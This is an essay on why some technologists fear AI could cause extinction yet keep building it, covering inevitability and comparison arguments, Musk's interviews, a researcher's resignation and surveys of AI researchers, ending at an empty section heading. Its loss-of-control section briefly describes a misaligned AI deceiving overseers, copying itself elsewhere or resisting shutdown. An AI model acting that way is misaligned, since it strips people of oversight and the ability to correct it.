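# Fatalism about AI risk among technologists, and the case for building AI anyway

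## The positions and the terms they use

Some people who build or finance the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that it could kill everyone, yet they continue their work. They tend to defend this in one of two ways. Some say that somebody will build it whatever any one person or company decides. Others say that a future without advanced AI would be worse than one with it, even with the danger, because living standards would stop rising or because everyone now alive would die of something else anyway.

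The combination reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading firms of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger, while still working at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

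For comparison, bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. That figure comes from *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. Hubinger's number is at least ten thousand times as large, covers ten years instead of fifty, and applies to everyone alive.

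Still, a person can state such a number and keep building AI without contradicting themselves, because a 10 percent chance of disaster isn't enough to decide whether to stop. That decision also depends on how likely the disaster would be if they stopped, and how good the world would be without the technology. The two defences are claims about those two quantities, and most of the dispute is about whether the claims are true.

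### Existential risk, p(doom) and superintelligence

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to and surveys several candidates. One can define the catastrophe by how things actually turn out or by how much the prospects worsen at the time, and one can measure the loss in expected value or in potential.

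P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number is hard to interpret without a specific outcome and time period, and speakers or reporters often leave one of them out. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, gave a figure of one in three at a conference in 2026. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reported this as the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade, while NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reported a broader outcome, either extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation. Turner called the figure intuitive, and it was not based on a formal model.

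Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence far exceeds them. Nobody has drawn a sharp line between the two. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does not define either term precisely, because his argument does not depend on exact definitions. Most p(doom) figures concern systems that do not exist yet. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that AI might soon begin to develop and improve itself.

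The central fear is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. Developers train these systems on large amounts of data rather than designing them part by part, and have no reliable way to give them the intended priorities. A system whose goals differed from its overseers' and whose abilities exceeded theirs might deceive them, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people could also passively cede control, without any system seizing it. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is.

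### Two kinds of fatalism, and pessimism

Fatalism about development is the belief that someone will build advanced AI whatever any person, firm or government does. Fatalism about the outcome is the belief that nothing one does will much change whether advanced AI turns out well or badly. People can hold either belief without the other. For example, an engineer who is sure superintelligence will arrive may still spend a career trying to make it safe, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed too.

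Plain pessimism is different from both. A pessimist assigns a high probability to catastrophe and thinks that action could lower it. Turner is clearly a pessimist in this sense, since he followed his estimate of one in three with "It depends on what we do next" and regards trustworthy AI as a solvable scientific problem. Someone's p(doom) therefore does not show whether they are a fatalist, because fatalism is a belief about how much people could change that probability. Even someone who puts it at 5 percent is a fatalist about the outcome if they think nothing could lower it.

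Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these positions. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a comparison of rival visions of AI, finds a "deterministic and fatalistic logic" in the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Yet the paper also reports that the institute sees a narrow window for international action. By the definitions above, the institute is extremely pessimistic about building superintelligence but not fatalistic in either sense, because it believes governments could prevent it. Fatalism about development can also be optimistic. The same paper finds a deterministic faith in markets in the writing of the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects the result to be prosperity.

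A forecast is also a weaker claim than fatalism. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes how Senator Richard Blumenthal, who thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, dismissed a pause by saying "I don't think it's going to happen". The study treats this as belief in technological inevitability, but it may instead have been a guess about how his colleagues would vote. The two are easy to confuse when the speaker is a legislator, because his own vote helps decide the outcome.

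The stronger version rests on an older idea, technological determinism. In its strong form, this is the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which cites Allan Dafoe's 2015 work for this definition, objects that much of human history does not fit the view. *On Inevitability* (2026) objects more simply that "inevitable" without a date covers the whole future, in which almost anything will happen at some point. Evidence can count for or against the claim that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years, but the claim that it is inevitable eventually gives nobody a reason to build it this year.

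### The two arguments for continuing

The argument from inevitability is that AI is coming anyway, so the people who worry about it may as well build it. In his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely, who rejects the argument, calls it perhaps the most common reply to talk of extinction. Its proponents reason that AGI is too useful not to build, and that if one laboratory abstains, another will build it less responsibly. Applied to a single person or firm, this is the replaceability argument, that abstaining achieves nothing because someone else, perhaps less careful, would do the same work.

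Critics say the premise suits those who use it. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote along with the idea that only they can keep the public safe. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes of a "veneer of inevitability" that gives governments an excuse for inaction. A convenient belief can still be true, but *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) raises a more awkward problem for the argument. It says that if AGI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. In that case their confidence helps cause the race, so it is poor independent evidence that nobody could have stopped it. Not all of them hold the belief, either. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer has urged the industry to rethink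 it.

Proponents of the argument from comparison accept that people could decline to build superintelligence but think they would be wrong to. Some point to the danger of stagnation, a long period of little or no growth in technology and living standards, which the investor Peter Thiel expects without AI. Bostrom points to death, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks every option carries risk, so a p(doom) is not enough to decide whether to build superintelligence without also considering the dangers of not building it.

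People often offer both arguments together, although they pull against each other. A little algebra shows where. Suppose a firm can build superintelligence or abstain. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if the firm builds and *s* the risk if a rival builds, and let *q* be the chance that a rival builds should the firm abstain. Let *A* be the value of a world in which AI goes well and *W* the value of a world without it, with catastrophe counting as zero. Then:

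- building is worth (1 − *r*)*A*
- abstaining is worth *q*(1 − *s*)*A* + (1 − *q*)*W*

If building is inevitable, *q* equals 1 and *W* drops out. How bad a world without AI would be makes no difference, because that world cannot happen, and the only remaining question is whether the firm is more careful than its rival. If it is no more careful, neither building nor abstaining does the world any good. The remaining reasons to build are salary, status and interesting work, which is the situation *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes for an engineer who expects disaster and thinks that their own acts barely affect the odds. The companion paper expresses doubt, however, that this explains most people in the laboratories.

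If instead the firm can prevent superintelligence, *q* is 0, and building is better only when *r* is below 1 − *W*/*A*. That threshold is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which building is still better in a given model. This comparison can settle whether to build only because someone has a choice, and according to the argument from inevitability, no one does.

If *q* is between 0 and 1, a person can give weight to both arguments. *q* may also depend on who is choosing. It may be close to 1 for one engineer and much lower for the United States and China acting together. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic, is unusually careful to separate these two levels. He gives a double-digit probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future and denies that its benefits currently justify the risk, so he rejects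 the argument from comparison for now. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may build superintelligence anyway. But he adds that coordinated and enforced restraint, lasting until people understand much better how to build it safely, could in principle solve this problem. A person who relies on inevitability alone therefore has a reason to support efforts that would make AI less inevitable. If they oppose all such efforts, they must also defend the argument from comparison.

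### Three meanings of "a world without AI"

The quantity *W* is also ambiguous, because a "world without AI" can mean a world with no AI at all, a world with AI frozen at today's level, or a world in which superintelligence comes later. Few people in this debate want the first. Turner would slow only the largest training runs and leave smaller laboratories and businesses free to develop practical applications. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem on Bostrom's reading to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

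Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well would raise this to about 1,400 by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, launching yields 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years per person, against 40 if nobody ever launches. Launching gives more expected years than never launching as long as the risk is below about 97 percent.

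Now let the alternative be a delay of two years, during which safety work halves the risk to 10 percent. About 5 percent of people die while waiting, the rest face the better odds, and the expected total is roughly 1,200 years. Delay wins, with the same 20 percent risk that looked easily worth taking a moment ago. (Had the two years brought the risk down only to 17 percent, launching at once would have won.)

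If AI were frozen at today's level, the highest risk worth accepting to build superintelligence would depend on how much existing tools could still improve medicine. If they added 20 years of life, this cutoff would fall only slightly, from 97 to about 96 percent. But Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence itself adds only 20 years. The frozen alternative would then match it, and no risk would be worth taking. All these calculations count only people now alive.

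### What each kind of evidence can show

The subject raises the questions of why people hold these positions and whether the positions are sound. Evidence on one question rarely settles the other, since people can reach a true belief for self-serving reasons.

Public statements show what someone was willing to say at a particular time, but they are weak evidence of the actual risk. The newsletter Big Technology calls the percentages guesswork but accepts that many of the fears are sincere, partly because warnings that invite pauses and hearings are poor marketing. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that some speakers do not deeply believe their own words. Quotations alone cannot show whether the speakers are sincere. Surveys help counter the habit of quoting whoever is most alarming or most relaxed, but their results depend on who answers and how the question defines the outcome, and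 even a large survey about an unprecedented event collects only guesses.

Researchers can use psychological experiments to test whether telling people that something is inevitable changes what they will accept or feel responsible for. The participants are seldom executives with billions of dollars committed, so applying the results to those executives requires an inference. Historical cases can refute sweeping claims such as "no one has ever stopped a technology", because a single technology that governments halted is a counterexample. They are much weaker evidence about the odds of stopping AI, which differs from each precedent in cost, usefulness and ease of detection.

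Economic data can show whether growth has slowed, but there is no data from a future in which AI development stops, so any claim about stagnation in that future is an extrapolation. Formal models make assumptions explicit and show which of them drives the answer, as changing the alternative did above, but they cannot show whether the inputs are correct. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that finding the best timeline all things considered would require factors he leaves out. Ethical argument can address some of these, such as whether people who may never be born count and whether anyone may impose a risk of catastrophe on others without their consent. It can also show what accepting a given cutoff commits a person to, but it cannot establish how probable catastrophe is.

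## What technologists have said in public

Elon Musk has made both main arguments for building AI despite the danger, several years apart. He helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and later started a rival, xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. He has discussed AI in long recorded interviews since at least 2018, so anyone can check the short quotations in the press against their context.

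### Musk from 2018 to 2026

In September 2018 the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Musk whether AI was one of his main worries. Musk answered, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that it worried him less than before, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". He had spent years trying to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and nobody had listened. He blamed the usual pace of regulation, in which officials tend to act only after a technology has killed people and then spend years on inquiries and rule-making. Carmakers resisted seat-belt rules for more than a decade, even though the safety figures were obvious. Musk thought such a delay would be too long for AI.

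Musk was fatalistic about AI's development and just as sure that people would not control the result, but he was not fatalistic about the outcome. "It could be terrible and it could be great," he said. He hoped to improve the odds by merging people with AI, which he gave as the long-term purpose of his brain-implant company Neuralink. His conclusion went further than his evidence, which was mostly that his own campaign had failed. When Rogan asked whether people had become more willing to listen, Musk said that maybe they would. Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI* also quoted him from the interview as saying he would rather be "optimistic and wrong" than pessimistic and right, an attitude that may help someone stay cheerful but has no bearing on how likely disaster is.

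In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on any system more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That June he told a conference in France that he had never expected anyone to agree and had wanted to say it "for the record", as Mollman reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (2023). He still asked for strong regulation and said people needed to minimise the chance of something going wrong. He also said that if an AI apocalypse came, he would want to be alive to see it.

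He made that last remark again in July 2025, while presenting xAI's chatbot Grok 4, and this time it became the headline. According to Hetzner (2025), *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, Musk asked whether an intelligence far above our own would be good or bad for humanity, and predicted that it would most likely be good. He then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the other possibility, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. In context, the remark is closer to a description of how he lives with a prospect that, by Hetzner's account, he found somewhat unnerving, though on its own it sounds like a reason for building AI. Even if curiosity were his reason, it would not give anyone else a reason to accept the risk.

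Between those two remarks, in October 2024, Musk told an investment conference in Saudi Arabia that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of "going bad", which need not mean extinction. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (2024) that he was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time.

Elon Musk made his clearest statement of the argument from inevitability in an episode of *The Katie Miller Podcast* released on 10 December 2025. Miller asked what he meant by saying that people would not need to work. In The Singju Post's transcript, Musk predicts that work will become optional, then complains that people confuse his predictions with his wishes. "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't," he said. eWeek's *Elon Musk's 'AI Nightmares'* (2025) and other press accounts also reported his remark that he had dreamed about AI many nights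 in a row.

The distinction between wishing and predicting is fair, but Musk runs one of the companies building AI. He cannot slow the whole industry, but he could slow xAI. To argue that xAI should go at full speed because he cannot slow the industry, he also needs the replaceability argument, that a slower xAI would change nothing because its rivals would fill the gap.

Two months later, in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Elon Musk*, Musk explained why he expects people to lose control of AI. He thought AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and that the human share of total intelligence would eventually fall below 1 percent. He said it would be "foolish to assume" that people could control something so much larger. When Patel suggested that this made him a doomer, Musk replied that he was trying to be realistic. He thought people could still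 influence the AI's values. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk reasoned that an AI with that aim would keep humans around because they are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that something else might be more interesting than humans, and that an AI could seek the truth in physics while lying to its overseers. Musk granted that he was offering probabilities, but he was not fatalistic about the outcome and said that trying was better than not trying.

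The largest change came in July 2026, in an interview with The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes. According to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and compared our position to that of chimpanzees. He saw no way to stop AI, and added that "perhaps even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it". He said the most likely result was incredible abundance for everyone. Seven months earlier, he had said he would "certainly" slow AI if he could. He had moved from the argument from inevitability to the argument from comparison, or at least added the second to the first.

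The interview also shows how a speaker can be credited with a probability that someone else brought up. The summary above the transcript says Musk maintains that killer robots have a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. In the exchange itself, Minton Beddoes brought up the figure twice. Musk first answered that the risk was "not zero", and the second time he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. She pointed out that ten years is sooner than that, and asked if he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. He said that "you can't do anything about it". But a passenger can decline to board, so his reply answers her question only if he has no such choice about AI.

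Musk talked about minimising the probability of a bad outcome and proposed a way to do it, though his motto in that interview, "enjoy the ride", might suggest he had given up. Under his proposal, leading laboratories would hold a call every few weeks and inspect each other's new models for a week or two before release. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had flagged. He wanted this to start immediately, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (2026). The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* adds that he would include Chinese laboratories. He also seems to think AI development can be slowed, since in September he wrote "Dario is right" in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for slower development.

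### The case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's founding argument is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among those leading its development. This goes further than the replaceability argument because it implies that a careful firm that abstains makes the world more dangerous by leaving the lead to firms that worry less. Hubinger has written on the Effective Altruism Forum that the company began with an "explicitly altruistic intent". He thinks the company is very good, and reminds readers that he works there.

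The argument depends on the "if", on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would otherwise lead, and on a less often discussed assumption that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race faster or more dangerous. The simple model of a firm and its rival assigns each a fixed risk of causing catastrophe. In reality, a new competitor may push the others to hurry, which would raise the risk from everyone.

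Musk's account of OpenAI's history gives a reason to doubt that a well-meaning firm can join a race without affecting its speed. In the July 2026 interview, he said that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had something close to a monopoly on AI. Anthropic later spun out of OpenAI, and Musk now considers it the leader. He said that these steps had sped up AI, "which wasn't really my intention". Musk is not a neutral witness, having fought OpenAI in court, and his account does not show that the world would have been safer with Google alone. He also drew a different lesson from it, saying that if "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", one can be sad about it or "join the club".

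Others appealed to competition in 2023 when they rejected the proposed pause, but they did not all mean the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and left Google to warn about its dangers, said the research would happen in China if it did not happen in America. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the matter "sort of a collective action problem". In such a problem, each party may prefer that everyone stops, but nobody wants to stop alone. A binding agreement can solve it, so Pichai's description is compatible with thinking that governments could halt development. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also said that nobody could plausibly implement the pause, but he didn't believe in the danger and thought that debating extinction was an absurd use of people's time, so he didn't need an excuse for accepting the risk.

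### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Coxon, 27, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. He said researchers can see the hazards but continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also said private companies should not be making this decision alone.

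In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the case for being at the frontier is weaker, because the benefit of Anthropic leading depends on how reckless its rivals are. Its staff have a strong incentive to see those rivals as reckless, and this is the part of the case that outsiders are least able to check.

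According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Coxon wants a coordinated slowdown, possibly with a temporary ban on making models more capable. He therefore rejects fatalism about development. His view doesn't depend on one resignation stopping anything, and he never claimed that it would.

Hubinger's reply the next day began "Jacob is correct here" and gave his estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade, a longer period than Coxon's warning, which was about the end of the 2020s. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and was "not clearly on track to". Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable" (Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted two current Anthropic employees who agreed with Coxon, so Hubinger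 was not the only one.

Several reports made errors about Hubinger. Salon said he worked at OpenAI, his former employer, and Business Today called him "Van". The Next Web's otherwise careful article made a less obvious error, reporting that Hubinger had said his employer was not on a path to finding a plan. His phrase, "not clearly on track", is weaker because it allows that Anthropic may be on track without anyone being able to tell.

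Hubinger may have stayed because he thinks his work lowers the chance of catastrophe. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026), describes the choice in the terms of the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that people who think an institution is going wrong can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). People who stay have access and influence, but they give up the freedom to speak that they would gain by leaving. Hubinger is unusual because he spoke bluntly in public and kept his job. But he doesn't estimate in his post how much his presence helps, and his decision to stay depends more on that than on the 10 percent.

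### Why some prefer a world with AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the argument from comparison in 2025, saying he would worry more about society if AI were not on the way. His remark means that he expects serious trouble without AI and thinks the technology could help, but it doesn't imply that AI is unstoppable. Peter Thiel makes the same kind of argument about stagnation. Musk's stop-button remark in 2026 rests on the other half of the comparison, how good things could be if AI goes well. Neither Hassabis nor Musk treats the comparison as a reason to ignore the danger. Musk's plan for laboratories to inspect each other's models builds on a proposal by Hassabis, who wants the American government to set up a body through which the industry would test its own models.

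Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in September 2026 that if the AI people build is not helping humanity and under human control, "it's not worth pursuing", Business Today reported. Musk expects abundance without human control and seems to think people could do well that way. Nadella's condition would rule out that future, though the two men may have the same hopes for medicine and living standards.

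### Whether talk of doom is marketing or a distraction

Critics explain this talk as self-promotion rather than the result of weighing risks. A Salon columnist makes the case most directly, arguing that claiming your company could end humanity is a form of self-flattery and can attract investment to firms that have not found a way to make a profit. The columnist cites Anthropic, which described the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in a post that also promoted its new security measures, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who warned electricity companies about AI attacks on the grid while offering them OpenAI products that might help.

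The examples suggest that companies use some warnings to sell things, but both concern hacking, which a customer can pay to be protected from. It is harder to see what Anthropic gains when its head of alignment science writes that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. The charge also doesn't fit the older statements well. Musk could not have been advertising xAI when he told Rogan in 2018 that people would not control AI, because the company did not exist yet.

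Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company too of gambling with people's lives, so he was probably not trying to promote it. According to the newsletter Big Technology, people who speak out against AI companies have a different incentive, because they can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, although its writer does not think this invalidates what they say.

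The usual reply to the charge that warnings about AI are marketing is that they hurt business. Big Technology argues that the warnings could lead to pauses in data-centre construction and hurt OpenAI and Anthropic as they prepare to sell shares to the public. Business Today reported that share prices fell as many investors sold after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development. This is decent evidence, but it is less direct than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares and the immediate losses fell on other companies and their investors. The sellers were also reacting to the prospect of a slowdown, so a company could still benefit from frightening people about its technology when nobody is proposing to restrict it.

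In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) says that whatever executives really believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid harms that AI is already causing. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But that opposition grew over years when executives regularly talked about extinction, so the talk cannot have been a very effective distraction. If the warnings do lead to pauses in data-centre construction, as Big Technology expects, they will have helped the people Lennard worries they would drown out. Her argument is stronger as a point about priorities, since even a sincere and accurate warning about 2035 can take up time that legislators might have spent on a current problem.

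Ball objects instead that the industry has set the terms of the debate. Journalists assume that the people who make the technology know best, and rarely ask where their estimates come from. He thinks the industry's leaders may have come to believe their own myth, in which only exceptional men could build something so dangerous and technical progress is practically a law of nature. His point about expertise is a good one. People who train large models learn a lot about what such models can do but much less about how governments would respond to a dangerous one, and any forecast of extinction has to cover both. This is a reason to give the builders' estimates less weight, but not to believe that the risk is low, because critics of the industry have no better record of forecasting events like this one.

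Some people are angrier because they believe the warnings. The writer Cal Newport took Hubinger at his word and titled his reply *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The executives are either exaggerating, which makes them guilty of misleading advertising, or they mean what they say and are imposing a risk of death on people who never agreed to it.

### Selection, money and jokes

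According to Fortune (2026), more senior people had made Coxon's argument at least four times since 2023. His post spread so widely partly because the public was ready for it, and its reach is not evidence that he was right. The Next Web notes that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far below Hubinger's figure, and some put it at effectively zero, but news outlets rarely focus on them.

Selection also happens inside the companies. Someone who concludes that nobody should build superintelligence will usually turn down the job or, like Coxon, leave it. Nearly all of those who remain have found a reason to stay that satisfies them, so an outsider who interviews them will repeatedly hear that superintelligence is inevitable or worth the risk. These reasons are popular among people who stayed, but they would be about as popular in that group if they were bad.

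Musk's financial interests make it hard to tell why his view changed. He first decided that nobody could stop AI, then built an AI company, and later began to think that perhaps nobody should stop it. The Economist remarked that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". SpaceX had recently listed its shares, and investors valued it at $1.6 trillion even after a steep fall. Seven months of progress may have persuaded him, or his views may have shifted to suit his investments, and it is impossible to tell which from the interviews. He also told The Economist that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, so Miller and Minton Beddoes may simply have met him in different moods. Statements against the speaker's own interests are more informative. Hubinger's admission about his own employer is an example, though it is better evidence that he is sincere than that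 his number is accurate.

In 2015, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The line is structured as a joke, though people often quote it as a confession. It does not give a considered probability or explain why he helped to found OpenAI later that year, but it does show that the idea of extinction was familiar enough in his circle to laugh about. A long interview he gave to Fortune's editor-in-chief in September 2026 is a better source for his position. Umoh reports that he said AI could escape human control and that companies should pace its development.

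## Surveys of AI researchers and the public

Most AI researchers have never publicly stated a p(doom), so quotations from executives and departing staff do not show how common it is to fear a catastrophe and still want AI built. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts in September 2026, is one of the largest attempts to measure this. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. It collected the responses for this paper in December 2024, well before the events that alarmed many people in the summer of 2026.

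### Researchers who see a serious risk and do not want to slow down

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes a survey by AI Impacts of researchers who had published at six major conferences and journals in 2023. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The survey also included two variants of the question, and across all three, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent at least a 25 percent chance.

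The median doubled from 5 percent a year earlier, while the mean rose less sharply, from 16.2 percent. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift from 5 to 10 would be enough to double the median.

AI Impacts also asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. They split almost evenly, with 34 percent choosing a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 percent in a year.

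If the people who answered the two questions were alike, between 14 and 51 percent of these researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and also wanted the current pace or a faster one. The lower limit is the smallest possible overlap between the 51 percent who gave that chance and the 63 percent who wanted that pace. The upper limit assumes that everyone in the first group was also in the second. This view is therefore clearly not limited to executives of AI companies.

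The sample also helps show how far financial interest explains this view. Portfolio reports that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. Many respondents therefore have no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI to protect. Their careers in AI may also bias them, but the financial interests of a few firms can't fully explain a view this common outside those firms.

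*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes. Many researchers with a high p(doom) therefore see a wide range of possible futures and do not necessarily expect the worst.

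These answers don't make the respondents fatalists. The question about pace presupposes that the pace could change, so someone who answers "faster" is saying that faster progress would be good, and may or may not think it inevitable. That answer is closer to the argument from comparison than to the argument from inevitability. Most respondents also seem to think that people can reduce the danger, since 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety.

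*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides more direct evidence against fatalism about the outcome, because the experts it surveyed expected human choices to make a large difference. The survey put 24 kinds of AI risk to 272 international experts over three rounds in late 2025. If business continued as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030. If governments and companies took practical precautions, the number fell to five. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so these figures are not estimates of extinction.

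More recent surveys suggest that support for slowing down may have grown, though they are small or hard to compare. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Almost half (48.5 percent) expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, but about 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. At least one in eight held both opinions. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the apparent rise from 34 percent could easily be due to chance.

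*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a higher figure, with more than half of the researchers in a new survey favouring slowing or stopping frontier AI. This figure also includes people who want to stop altogether, so the two results may be compatible.

AI Impacts' question doesn't separate caution from opposition. Someone who would never build AGI and someone who would like it in fifty years would both probably choose a slower pace, though the second might agree with Bostrom about almost everything except the date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey by Field with a better question. It asked when people should build AGI and offered four answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

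### Interviews with company staff

A good survey of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would show whether Hubinger's position is typical there. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has instead published interviews with twelve current and former employees, which can't show what share of staff agree. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade, which broadly agrees with Coxon, acknowledges these biases in the sample.

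The interviews are still useful as a record of people's reasons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, a number he considers absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. This is a stronger defence than replaceability, the argument that his leaving would change nothing, because it requires his work to do some good. It is also easier to test, at least in principle, by checking whether a particular research programme has made any model safer.

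People who accept that AI poses a high risk evidently reach different conclusions about where to work. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary. Jeffrey Ladish, the only person in the series from Anthropic, left the company because he thinks AI needs real government oversight.

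### What the public believes

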